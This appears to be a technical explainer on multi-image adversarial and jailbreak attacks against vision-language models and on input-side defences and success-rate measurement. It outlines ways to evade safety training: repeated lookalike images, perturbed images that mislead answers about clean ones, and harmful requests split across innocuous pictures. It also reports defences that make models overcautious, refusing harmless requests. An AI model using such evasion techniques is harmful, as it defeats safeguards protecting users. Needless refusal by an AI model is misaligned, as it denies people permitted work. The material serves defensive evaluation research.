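# Defences against multi-image adversarial attacks on vision-language models

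## How several images can carry an attack

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, compare charts and work through web pages from screenshots. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but that training tends to be strongest for text, and attackers have used images to get around it. An adversarial image is one made or altered to make the model misbehave.

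Early research on these attacks mostly used a single image. Current models accept many, so an attacker can try images in turn, make several act together, or split a request across them. Input-side defences remove, alter or block inputs before the model answers. Whether they can stop a multi-image attack depends a good deal on how the model combines its images.

### From pixels to vectors

Most open vision-language models share the layout that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes as typical. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A connector, also called a projector or adapter, converts these vectors into the kind the language model works with. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the vectors for the user's words as one sequence and generates an answer. The open model in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*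 (2025) has exactly these three parts.

The parts can differ enormously in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion, and trained only a connector of 50 million between them. If the encoder turns an image $x$ into patch vectors, and the connector turns those into a sequence $Z$, then the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

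$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

where $f$ is the language model, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ holds the vectors for the question, and the semicolon puts one sequence after the other. The language model uses the image vectors "as if they were token embeddings", a token being a word or a piece of one. Nothing in the formula marks $Z$ as less trustworthy than the question. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

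Vision-language models share a general layout, but their connectors differ. According to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), the connector in LLaVA keeps one vector for every patch, the one in Qwen2.5-VL merges four neighbouring patches into one, and the one in Idefics2 compresses the image to a fixed-size representation. A filter that runs its own encoder therefore does not measure exactly what the language model receives.

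Each additional image adds its vectors to the end of the sequence, often with a short text label between images. The whole sequence is part of one context, which is everything the model can draw on for its answer. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches, and twenty such pictures need 25,920. The guide gives a limit of 20 images per message on the claude.ai website and 600 per request from a program (100 for models with a smaller context). OpenAI's *Images and vision* gives a limit of 1,500 per request.

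At every layer of the language model, a mechanism called attention recomputes each vector, partly from the vectors before it. By the later layers, the vectors that represent the third photograph therefore depend on the first two. The model needs this to answer questions such as "which of these is the odd one out?", but it also means that an altered image can affect how the model interprets an unaltered one.

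How well a model combines images depends on its training. Lee and colleagues trained their connector only on single images. On six single-image tasks, the model scored 50.9% with the images and 41.7% without them. On eight multi-image tasks, the images raised the score only from 37.8% to 39.6%. A model this poor at relating images is presumably also hard to attack with a request divided among them. Operators of commercial models can't count on this weakness for protection, since Anthropic advertises joint analysis of several images, and images from earlier turns of a conversation remain available in later ones.

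### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The vectors above are embeddings. An embedding is a vector that stands for an item, such as a word, a patch or a whole image, and a well-trained encoder gives items with similar content vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

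Suppose an encoder used only two numbers per image, and gave one photograph of a dog the embedding (3, 4), a second photograph of the same dog (4, 3), and a scanned invoice (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine similarity of the two dog photographs is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 24/25 = 0.96, and that of the first dog photograph and the invoice is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would treat the dog photographs as near-duplicates but would not flag the invoice. Vector length does not affect the result, so (6, 8) and (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The same calculation applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

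The same measure can compare a picture with a phrase if training has put both into one space, as it has in CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders. CLIP classifies a picture by embedding it and a short description of each candidate class, then choosing the description most similar to the picture (Fu and Zhang, 2026, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*).

A cosine value means little unless you know where it was measured. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector at different depths of their language model. The similarity was 0.02 where the vectors enter the model, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. The image vectors already carried content when they entered the model, although they pointed in different directions from the text vectors. A simple classifier working on the connector's output could tell the patches of an object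 from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A threshold that suits one encoder or layer may not suit another.

### Perturbations, goals and access

Many adversarial images are ordinary pictures plus a perturbation, a small change to the pixel values. Researchers limit the change with a budget. In the notation of Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy

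$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $p$ fixes how to measure size. The usual choice for images is $p = \infty$, which caps the change to every single pixel value and allows all of them to change at once. With $p = 0$ the budget limits how many values change, and each of those may change by any amount. Budgets under different choices of $p$ are not comparable.

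Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 32/255 lets each value move by up to about 12.5% of the full range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 68 to 132. A budget of 12/255 allows about 4.7%, which keeps the same value between 88 and 112. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) chose 12/255 in *LAMP* to keep the change imperceptible. A much smaller budget can mislead a bare encoder. In a comparison that Fu and Zhang report, a budget of 1/255, or 0.4% of the range, cut CLIP's accuracy on photographs of pets from 87.4% to 1.0%.

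The budget describes only this type of adversarial image. A picture that an attacker composes from scratch, such as one containing written words, has no clean original, so the budget doesn't apply to it. This matters for any defence that works by removing small pixel changes, because such a picture has no changes to remove.

Attackers also have different goals. NIST separates integrity violations, where the system produces wrong output that suits the attacker, from misuse enablement, where the attacker gets round restrictions on what the system may produce, as in a jailbreak. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes classical adversarial attacks, which lower accuracy, from jailbreaks, which get the model to produce unsafe content. The distinction is easy to miss because both literatures report an "attack success rate". Ishmam and colleagues count an incorrect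 answer to an ordinary question about some pictures as a success, while jailbreak studies count a harmful answer to a harmful question. A defence's results on one measure therefore don't show how well it would do on the other.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which public image encoder a closed product uses. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. Closed models are safer than open ones here, but the advantage is limited because adversarial images sometimes transfer, meaning that images prepared on an open model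 also work on a closed one.

An attacker might know the model but not the defence, or know the defence but little about the model. For example, they might have a copy of an open model without knowing that a filter screens its inputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and NIST's definition of white-box includes such attacks. NIST also warns that defences in this field have looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

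### Three forms of multi-image attack

How a filter can handle a multi-image attack depends on which images arrive, when they arrive, and whether any of them would work alone. These differences divide the attacks into three forms.

**Similar images tried in turn.** Each image is a complete attempt, independent of the others, and the attacker needs only one to work. For example, a teenager who wants a plant-identification app to call a dandelion an orchid might upload thirty almost identical photographs before one comes back as "orchid". The only sign of the attack, if there is one, is the run of similar images, which a near-duplicate filter can detect only if it has a record of earlier uploads. If the attacker starts a new conversation for every attempt, the model receives only one image each time. The record therefore has to be kept outside the conversation, and someone has to decide whose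 uploads to compare and for how long.

**Altered images that act together with clean ones.** All the images arrive in one prompt, but only some carry a perturbation. For example, a shopper might ask a model to compare four bicycles on a web page where one seller has subtly altered two of the photographs. The model then gets the gears wrong on a bicycle whose photograph nobody altered. Ishmam and colleagues describe this threat, in which the attacker posts pictures or serves advertisements but doesn't control the user's text or the number and order of the images that the model processes together. Because the user is the victim, it is better to find the altered images and remove or clean them than to block the whole request. The altered images may show quite different things, so a filter should not rely on them resembling each other.

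**An attacker can split a request across dissimilar images.** Suppose a museum's chatbot has instructions not to give away the answer to a treasure hunt. A visitor sends a photograph of a clock, a photograph of a staircase and a drawing of a fox, and asks how they fit together. No picture refers to the hunt and no two look alike, but combined with the question they amount to a request for the answer. Jain and colleagues make the general point that a combined input can be harmful even when each component looks innocuous in isolation. The pictures may also be unaltered, which leaves no perturbation for a defence to remove.

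The forms can overlap. An attacker could put thirty lookalikes into a single request instead of sending them one by one, so that they share a context and may affect one another. An attacker could also spread the clock, the staircase and the fox over three turns of a conversation. A filter that checks only the newest message would then never process all the parts together, although the model would.

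### Where input-side defences stand

Jia and colleagues sort defences by where they act. Safety training changes the model's parameters so that it refuses more reliably. Some methods monitor or adjust the model's internal values while it is generating. Output checks inspect the finished answer and block or rewrite it. Input-side defences act before the input reaches the model, so the user gets $M(D(\text{text}, \text{images}))$ instead of $M(\text{text}, \text{images})$, where $M$ is the model and $D$ is the defence. $D$ might drop an image, blur or re-encode it, or refuse the request. Transformations meant to destroy a perturbation are called purification.

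A company that builds a product on somebody else's closed model cannot retrain the model or look inside it, but it does control what it sends. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences against small perturbations have typically assumed full access to the model they protect, which such a company lacks. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) proposes a defence for this situation that treats the model as a black box. It transcribes several variants of an image into text and checks whether image and text are consistent. Jia and colleagues observe that add-on defences of this type move easily from one model to another, though they take extra time. The company can also change the filter in an afternoon if a new attack appears, which is faster than anyone could redo safety training.

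A method that needs no retraining may still not work with a closed model. Some of the training-free methods in Fu and Zhang's overview leave the parameters unchanged but alter the image's embedding partway through the model, which an operator who can only send images and read answers cannot do.

An input-side defence runs before the model, so it must guess the answer from the inputs, whereas an output check can read it. The input-side defence has the advantage when an attack produces a wrong answer, because "three white cars" looks harmless to an output check even if there were four. An input-side defence also cannot observe how the model relates one image to another, which matters when a request is split between images. It may not even have the right pixels. Anthropic's models shrink a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449 or less before processing it, so a customer's filter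 that examines the original is checking a different image from the one the model receives. Input-side defences also have only weak evidence of intent, since a user who sends ten nearly identical pictures may be probing for a weakness or may want to know which photograph is the sharpest.

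## What an attack success rate counts

Most claims that a defence works rest on a fall in the attack success rate, or ASR. For $N$ queries, with $y_i$ the model's response to query $i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i)$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Thirty successes on 60 queries make an ASR of 50%. The arithmetic is trivial, but two research teams can both apply it and measure quite different things, because it leaves open what counts as a success and how many responses the attacker may collect for each query.

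Ishmam and colleagues count wrong answers to ordinary questions about pictures, which are easy to judge because each answer can be compared with the correct one. This count includes mistakes the model would also have made on clean pictures, so the error rate on clean pictures should be reported with it. In a jailbreak study, the judge has to recognise when a response gives harmful help, which is hard to do.

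### Units and attempts

Several images per query often means several responses per query, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Let $s_{ik} = 1$ if image $k$ breaks query $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{single-image success of } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_{ik}, \qquad \text{any-image success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_k s_{ik}$$

If an attack counts as successful when any of its images succeeds, its success rate is at least as high as that of the best single image and can be much higher. If all the images go into one prompt, the model gives only one response, so it is natural to count success per prompt.

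It is sometimes hard to tell from published numbers what an attack success rate (ASR) counts. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (Hao, Hooi and colleagues, 2024) attacks models with sets of altered versions of one picture. Its ASR formula has one response per instruction, although the attack produces one output per image. The paper also tests three commercial models with 60 queries and reports an ASR of 49.59% for Gemini on requests about illegal activity. That figure can't be a
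 simple share of the 60 queries, because 29 successes would give 48.33% and 30 would give 50%.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study of two attacks on a text model, Llama 2. The study credited its own attack with 89% and an older one with 31%. But the older attack had one response per question, while the newer one had 392 and needed only its most promising response to succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

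$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p$ = 1% and $K$ = 392, that is 98%. An attack that almost never works can therefore have a nearly perfect ASR.

As a baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 unaltered questions from another study to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. On 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60%, which makes them look less effective than asking the unaltered question repeatedly.

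An attack that tries twenty images in turn gets twenty attempts. To attribute its success to the images, a researcher would also have to give a single image twenty attempts, and ideally do the same for the question without an image.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, showed that this method can count an answer as a refusal. They told three vision-language models to answer each question and then apologise. On a set of jailbreak pictures, the ASR fell nearly to zero. On a benchmark of harmless questions, where the models had previously refused nothing, the measured refusal rate rose to nearly 100%. Yet InternVL2, the strongest of the three, lost only a little accuracy on that benchmark, so it was still answering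 the questions.

Keyword matching can also count refusals as successful attacks. When Guo and colleagues added descriptions of the pictures to questions for Qwen2.5, a text model, its measured ASR on one set of questions rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. They read the responses and found that the model had often declined without using any of the phrases on the keyword list.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort responses into harmful and harmless. Hao and colleagues use one called Beaver-dam-7B. The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model the question, the response and a written scoring rubric. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o mini to decide whether a response is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is. They count an attack as successful if the combined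 score, rescaled from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5.

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success differently. GPT-5 scores each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 4 or 5 counts as a success. By this rule, the ASR of 16 models ranged from 2.17% to 78.38%. GPT-5 itself had the lowest ASR, which may be biased, since there is evidence that model judges favour their own output.

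Two judges can give very different attack success rates for the same responses. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran eight attack variants against six vision-language models and scored every response with both GPT-4 and HarmBench's trained classifier. For an attack that puts written text in the picture, the average ASR was 51.7% under GPT-4 and 25.1% under the classifier. For one based on perturbations, it was 46.1% and 42.1%. Attacks with visible harmful content rank above perturbation attacks under GPT-4 but below them under the classifier. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often describe the harmful content of a picture without carrying out the request, and that GPT-4 counts the description as harm. The choice of judge could therefore change whether an operator picks a filter for written text or one for perturbations.

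### How often judges disagree with people

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two judges who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues compared keyword matching with a trained classifier called Llama Guard, most values were near zero or negative.

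Rubric judges do better than that. The one Chen and colleagues used agreed with human labels 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.594 (which implies about 51% agreement by chance). But ASRs from a second judge, from a different company, differed from the first judge's by up to 18 points. Chen and colleagues therefore put more weight on an effect's direction than on its size when the size is near 10 points.

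*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five text-based attack methods. People labelled only responses that a separate automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and they found only 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four established judges did only slightly better than chance. This result applies to hard cases, not to everything a model outputs, because the sample left out plain refusals, which any judge gets right. Combining judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

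*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. If the reported ASR is 60% and half of the flagged responses are harmless, the corrected ASR is 30%. The correction ignores successful attacks that the judge missed, so the result can be too low. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest corrected ASR. That attack collected the most responses per query, and each additional response is another chance for a false positive.

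A judge's false positives can also inflate the measured success of multi-image attacks. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. With twenty images per query and no real successes, the measured any-image success would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A filter that let only five of the images through would lower this to 23% and look like a strong defence, although it had prevented no successful attacks. Errors on responses to nearly identical images are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller, but anyone who reports any-image success should still have people check the responses the judge flags.

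A judge's errors can also depend on the system it is judging. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then the expected measurement is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems whose true success rate is 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured ASR is 60%. The same could happen to one model with and without a defence. If cleaning the images makes the model's answers shorter or vaguer, the judge may make different mistakes on them, which would change the measured ASR even if the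 true success rate stayed the same.

### Harmfulness, intent and detail

Jia and colleagues replace the simple yes/no verdict in their benchmark with three scores. Harmfulness ($H$, from 1 to 10) rates how bad the consequences would be if someone acted on the response. Intent alignment ($A$, from 1 to 5) rates how far the response does what the request asked. Detail ($D$, also from 1 to 5) rates how much a reader could do with it without looking anything up. An attack succeeds only if

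$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3$$

A response that is harmful and on topic but vague is "borderline" and doesn't count as a success.

This strict rule lowers the ASR considerably. On MiniGPT-4, an older open model that many of these studies use, five white-box attacks had ASRs from 15.4% to 62.9%, and all five had average detail scores below 3. Jia and colleagues point out that the model may be withholding the details or may be unable to provide them. If it is unable, a more capable model with the same safety training might provide them, which matters to anyone planning to upgrade.

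The scores also show differences that the ASR doesn't capture. Under one attack, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Doubao-Seed had the same average harmfulness (5.64), although their ASRs were 50.7% and 28.3%. Doubao-Seed's answers scored lower on alignment (2.78 against 3.33) and detail (2.08 against 2.98), so they were less useful to an attacker but no milder. Under another attack, GPT-5 averaged high on detail (3.70) and low on harmfulness (1.76), which is what long, safe answers would produce. These averages don't show whether the same responses scored high on all three measures, so they can supplement the ASR but not replace it.

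Success rules this different make it risky to compare papers. For one perturbation attack on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, Weng and colleagues measured an ASR of 65.5% with GPT-4 as judge and 60.0% with the classifier. Jia and colleagues measured 15.4% for the same attack on the same version, but they used different queries as well as a different rule, and the published rates don't show how much of the gap each explains. Small differences in image preparation can also change the ASR. Chen and colleagues rendered one type of composite picture in two ways that differed in padding and borders, and the ASR on a small open model was 60% for one and 41% for the other.

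According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Few pairs of papers on multi-image attacks would meet both conditions. A comparison within one paper, with the same queries, judge and number of attempts, is usually the best evidence available.

### What an average mixes together

The choice of questions can change an ASR as much as the choice of judge. Hao and colleagues report an average of 77.75% for their multi-image attack on MiniGPT-4, over 13 scenarios. The same table has results for the bare questions without any image ("plain text") and for an earlier image attack. The scenarios fall into two groups that behave very differently:

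| Scenarios | Plain text | Earlier image attack | Multi-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, such as fraud, malware and hate speech | 4.0% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| Five: legal, financial and health advice, political lobbying, government decisions | 78.7% | 87.6% | 96.6% |
| All 13 | 32.7% | 43.4% | 77.75% |

Before any attack, the judge counted MiniGPT-4's answers to nearly four in five questions in the second group as harmful. Hao and colleagues read this as a sign that the model is more vulnerable on advice. Another explanation is that many such questions aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues went through ten supposedly forbidden political questions in a different study and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not.

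Including the five easy scenarios, which cover advice and politics, raises the attack's success rate from 66% to 78%. It also makes the attack's effect look smaller, because the attack adds only 18 points to the plain-text rate in those scenarios, compared with 62 in the others. Plain text alone produces about 33 of the 77.75 points in the headline rate, and 30 of those 33 come from the five easy scenarios.

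This also limits what a defence can appear to achieve. A filter that removed every attack image would return the model to plain text, which still gives an ASR of 32.7% on these questions. The filter would have stopped the image attack completely, but the measured ASR would have fallen by little more than half.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a better set of questions and a control. GPT-4o's ASR was 1.3% with the question alone, 0.0% with an unrelated harmless picture added, and 28.4% with one type of attack image. Nearly all of the 28.4% is therefore due to the attack image.

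### Points, percentages and sampling error

Hao and colleagues describe their lead over the earlier attack on MiniGPT-4 as 34.37%, which is the difference in percentage points between 77.75% and 43.38%. In relative terms, the ASR rose by 79%. For defences, the two measures can rank results in opposite orders. Jia and colleagues tested AdaShield, a defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt, on GPT-4o. It lowered the ASR of one attack from 9.67% to 1.27%, a drop of 8.4 points, or 87%. It lowered the ASR of another from 56.60% to 37.93%, a larger drop in points (18.7) but a smaller relative one (33%). The drop in points is the number of successful attacks prevented per 100 queries, and the relative drop is the share of previously successful attacks prevented.

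Hao and colleagues claim "a 22.99% reduction" for their own near-duplicate filter, which could be in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. An attack success rate of 77.75% would fall to 54.8% in the first case and 59.9% in the second.

Small query sets add a lot of noise. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ measured on $N$ independent queries is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

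At 50% and 60 queries, the margin is about 13 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Hao and colleagues used 60 queries from three scenarios for their commercial models. If that means 20 for each scenario, the margin is 22 points. In that case, the ASRs for illegal activity are much too close to rank the models: 49.59% for Gemini, 54.97% for Qwen and 60.11% for ChatGLM.

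To halve the margin of error, a researcher needs four times as many queries. Chen and colleagues used 313 queries, which gives a margin of about 5.5 points. Running the same queries with and without the defence and comparing the results query by query also helps, because hard and easy queries then affect both sides equally. Even with that design and three responses per query, Chen and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 10 points, and they calculate that a replication would need 830 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. A five-point improvement on 60 queries is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works. The margin covers only chance variation in which queries were in the set, so a biased judge can make the result less accurate without widening the margin.

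### What a defence needs besides a low ASR

A filter that blocks every request has an ASR of zero. Guo and colleagues suspected that some celebrated defences achieved low ASRs partly by refusing harmless requests. One of these defences fine-tunes the model on a safety dataset called VLGuard. In its published results, the ASR of LLaVA-1.5 on a set of jailbreak pictures fell from 90.4% to zero. When Guo and colleagues asked models with this defence to describe harmless pictures, the models frequently refused. They also refused many questions from a jailbreak benchmark that its makers had reworded to be harmless. Some of those questions made little sense without their original picture, so the increase in refusals over the undefended model is more informative than the refusal rate itself. AdaShield had the same problem. A report on a defence therefore needs to include the refusal rate on harmless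 requests.

An attack success rate (ASR) also needs a task-accuracy figure beside it, because a defence can make answers worse without refusing. Weng and colleagues measured accuracy on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures, scored from 0 to 1. CIDER, a detector that cleans the image and checks how its match with the text changes, lowered the average ASR of one perturbation attack from 36.5% to 4.3%. It also lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.29 and LLaVA-1.5's from 0.31 to 0.19. JailGuard, which compares the model's responses to altered copies of the input, lowered the smaller MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 0.23 to 0.04. Weng and colleagues think both detectors mistake many clean inputs for attacks.

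Accuracy on a general benchmark can't replace a measure of how often a model refuses harmless requests. Fine-tuning on VLGuard didn't lower accuracy on MM-Vet, where LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 0.31 and Qwen-VL went from 0.49 to 0.50. Weng and colleagues had mixed 5,000 ordinary examples into the training, which may have helped. But MM-Vet also has few questions that resemble forbidden ones, whereas Guo and colleagues took their harmless requests from safety datasets, where an overcautious model is most likely to refuse. The harmless set has to contain the cases that the particular defence might get wrong. For example, a near-duplicate filter wouldn't affect the score on any single-image benchmark, because it would never have two images to compare, so a fair test for it would include harmless requests with several similar photographs.

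Accuracy also helps to explain a low ASR. Two of the models that Weng and colleagues tested resisted pictures of written text largely because they didn't understand the task. InstructBLIP just repeated the words in the picture, and MiniGPT-4 replied that it couldn't generate images. Wang and colleagues, in *MMJailBench*, add a conditional rate that leaves such cases out:

$$\mathrm{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

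where $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the number of inputs that the model misread or misunderstood. With 200 successes and 400 misread inputs out of 1,000, the ASR is 20% and the conditional rate 33%. A defence that blurs every picture until the model can't read it would lower the ASR, but it might leave the conditional rate where it was. The protection would be real, at the price of a model that can't read its users' receipts.

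All these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Defences that do well in such tests have often failed against adaptive attacks, so Chen and colleagues want adaptive testing before anyone deploys a defence based on their findings.

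## Why the average depends on which queries each image breaks

Every success rate for a set of images comes from a table with one row per query and one column per image. Cell $s_{ik}$ is 1 if image $k$ broke query $i$ and 0 otherwise. Single-image success, $S_k$, is the mean of column $k$. Any-image success, $U$, is the mean of the row maxima, which is the share of rows with at least one 1.

If a filter cuts the set to one image $k$, the success rate falls from $U$ to $S_k$. That gap is the most such a filter can remove, and a filter that lets two or three images through usually removes less. For $K$ images with the same single-image success $S$, the gap has limits:

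$$0 \;\le\; U - S \;\le\; \min\big(1 - S,\ (K-1)S\big)$$

Where it falls between them depends on how far the images' successes overlap.

If four images all break the same four queries out of ten, any-image success is 40%, the same as for one image, and filtering gains nothing. In the table below, each image still breaks four of the ten queries, but the sets of broken queries overlap as little as possible.

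| Query | A | B | C | D | Any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Any-image success is now 100%, and cutting the set to one image lowers it by 60 points, to 40%. Each of the four single-image rates is 40% in both cases, so if a paper reports only those rates, readers can't tell how much a filter would help.

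Real images rarely have equal success rates. A near-duplicate filter keeps the first image it receives, and the attacker can send the strongest one first, so a cautious operator would count on a drop of only $U - \max_k S_k$.

### Two things called diversity

Diversity can mean that images differ in which queries they break (per-query diversity), which widens the gap. It can also mean that queries differ in how hard they are to break, which narrows the gap.

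To see why, replace the ones and zeros with probabilities, since a model may answer the same input differently each time. Let $p_{ik}$ be the chance that image $k$ breaks query $i$ on one try. If tries are independent, then

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[1 - \prod_k (1 - p_{ik})\Big]$$

Suppose an attacker has four images and single-image success averages 40%. If every image has an independent 0.4 chance of breaking each query, any-image success is $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%. Now suppose every image has a 0.8 chance on the same half of the queries and no chance on the other half. Single-image success is still 40%, but four tries break 99.8% of the first half and none of the second, so any-image success is only about 50%.

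This is because $g(p) = 1 - (1-p)^4$ is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Raising a query's chance from 0 to 0.4 adds 87 percentage points to its any-image success, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 13. Making one query harder and another easier by the same amount therefore lowers the attacker's average any-image success. This holds for any number of tries $K$ above one, because the second derivative of $1-(1-p)^K$, which is $-K(K-1)(1-p)^{K-2}$, is never positive. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average.

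Differences between images have the opposite effect and raise any-image success. If the success chances are still 0.8 and zero, but half the queries are vulnerable only to images A and B and the other half only to C and D, each image still breaks 40% of queries on average. But every query faces two images that each have a 0.8 chance of breaking it, so any-image success is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. In general, if a query's average success chance across images stays fixed, the chance that all the images fail is highest when they are equally strong on that query.

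| Chances of success, average 0.4 | One image, one try | Four images, one try each | One image, four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 everywhere | 40% | 87% | 87% |
| Half the queries 0.8, half 0, same for every image | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Each query 0.8 for two images, 0 for the other two | 40% | 96% | 50% |

The last column matters for a filter that limits images but not answers. If the attacker can ask four times with the surviving image, the filter gains nothing in the first two rows, where its apparent benefit came entirely from reducing the number of tries. In the third row it still removes 46 points. Removing images rather than attempts is worthwhile only if the images have per-query diversity in this stricter sense. A table with one answer per cell can't distinguish this diversity from luck, because four copies of the same image would also produce four different columns.

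A statistical model from educational testing helps to separate the two kinds of diversity. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each AI model $m$ a safety ability $\theta_m$ and each test item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$ (how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones):

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

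One could fit the same formula to a single AI model under many attack images, with one $\theta$ per image. Two images with the same $\theta$ would be equally likely to break any given query, so any repeatable difference in which queries they break would be a misfit. A large misfit would be evidence that removing images does more than removing attempts.

### Does the variety of queries protect the average?

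Hao and colleagues write that once their near-duplicate filter has removed the similar images, the average falls "due to the diversity of queries in the scenario". This explanation is right if "diversity" means that different images break different queries, and the evidence they cite is about this kind of diversity. It is wrong if they mean that the queries vary in difficulty, because a wide spread of difficulty leaves less for the filter to remove.

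That evidence is a figure showing whether altered versions of a picture succeeded or failed on each of ten questions from their Fraud scenario. Hao and colleagues conclude that the versions differ both in overall strength and in which questions they break. The filter depends on this pattern. But with only ten questions, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. If each mark stands for a single answer, some of the pattern is also due to chance. The figure also doesn't show how much the images overlap in the questions they break in the other twelve scenarios, which contribute most of the average.

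Their scenario results give a rough upper limit on what the filter can remove, assuming the attack succeeds at least as often with one surviving image as with no image. The limit is the amount the attack added to the plain-text rate, which on MiniGPT-4 was 18 points in the five scenarios on advice and politics and 62 in the other eight. Averaged over all 13, the limit is 45 points, and 38 of those come from the eight harder scenarios. Adding easy scenarios to a test set makes its queries more varied in difficulty but reduces what a filter can remove on average, which makes this defence look worse.

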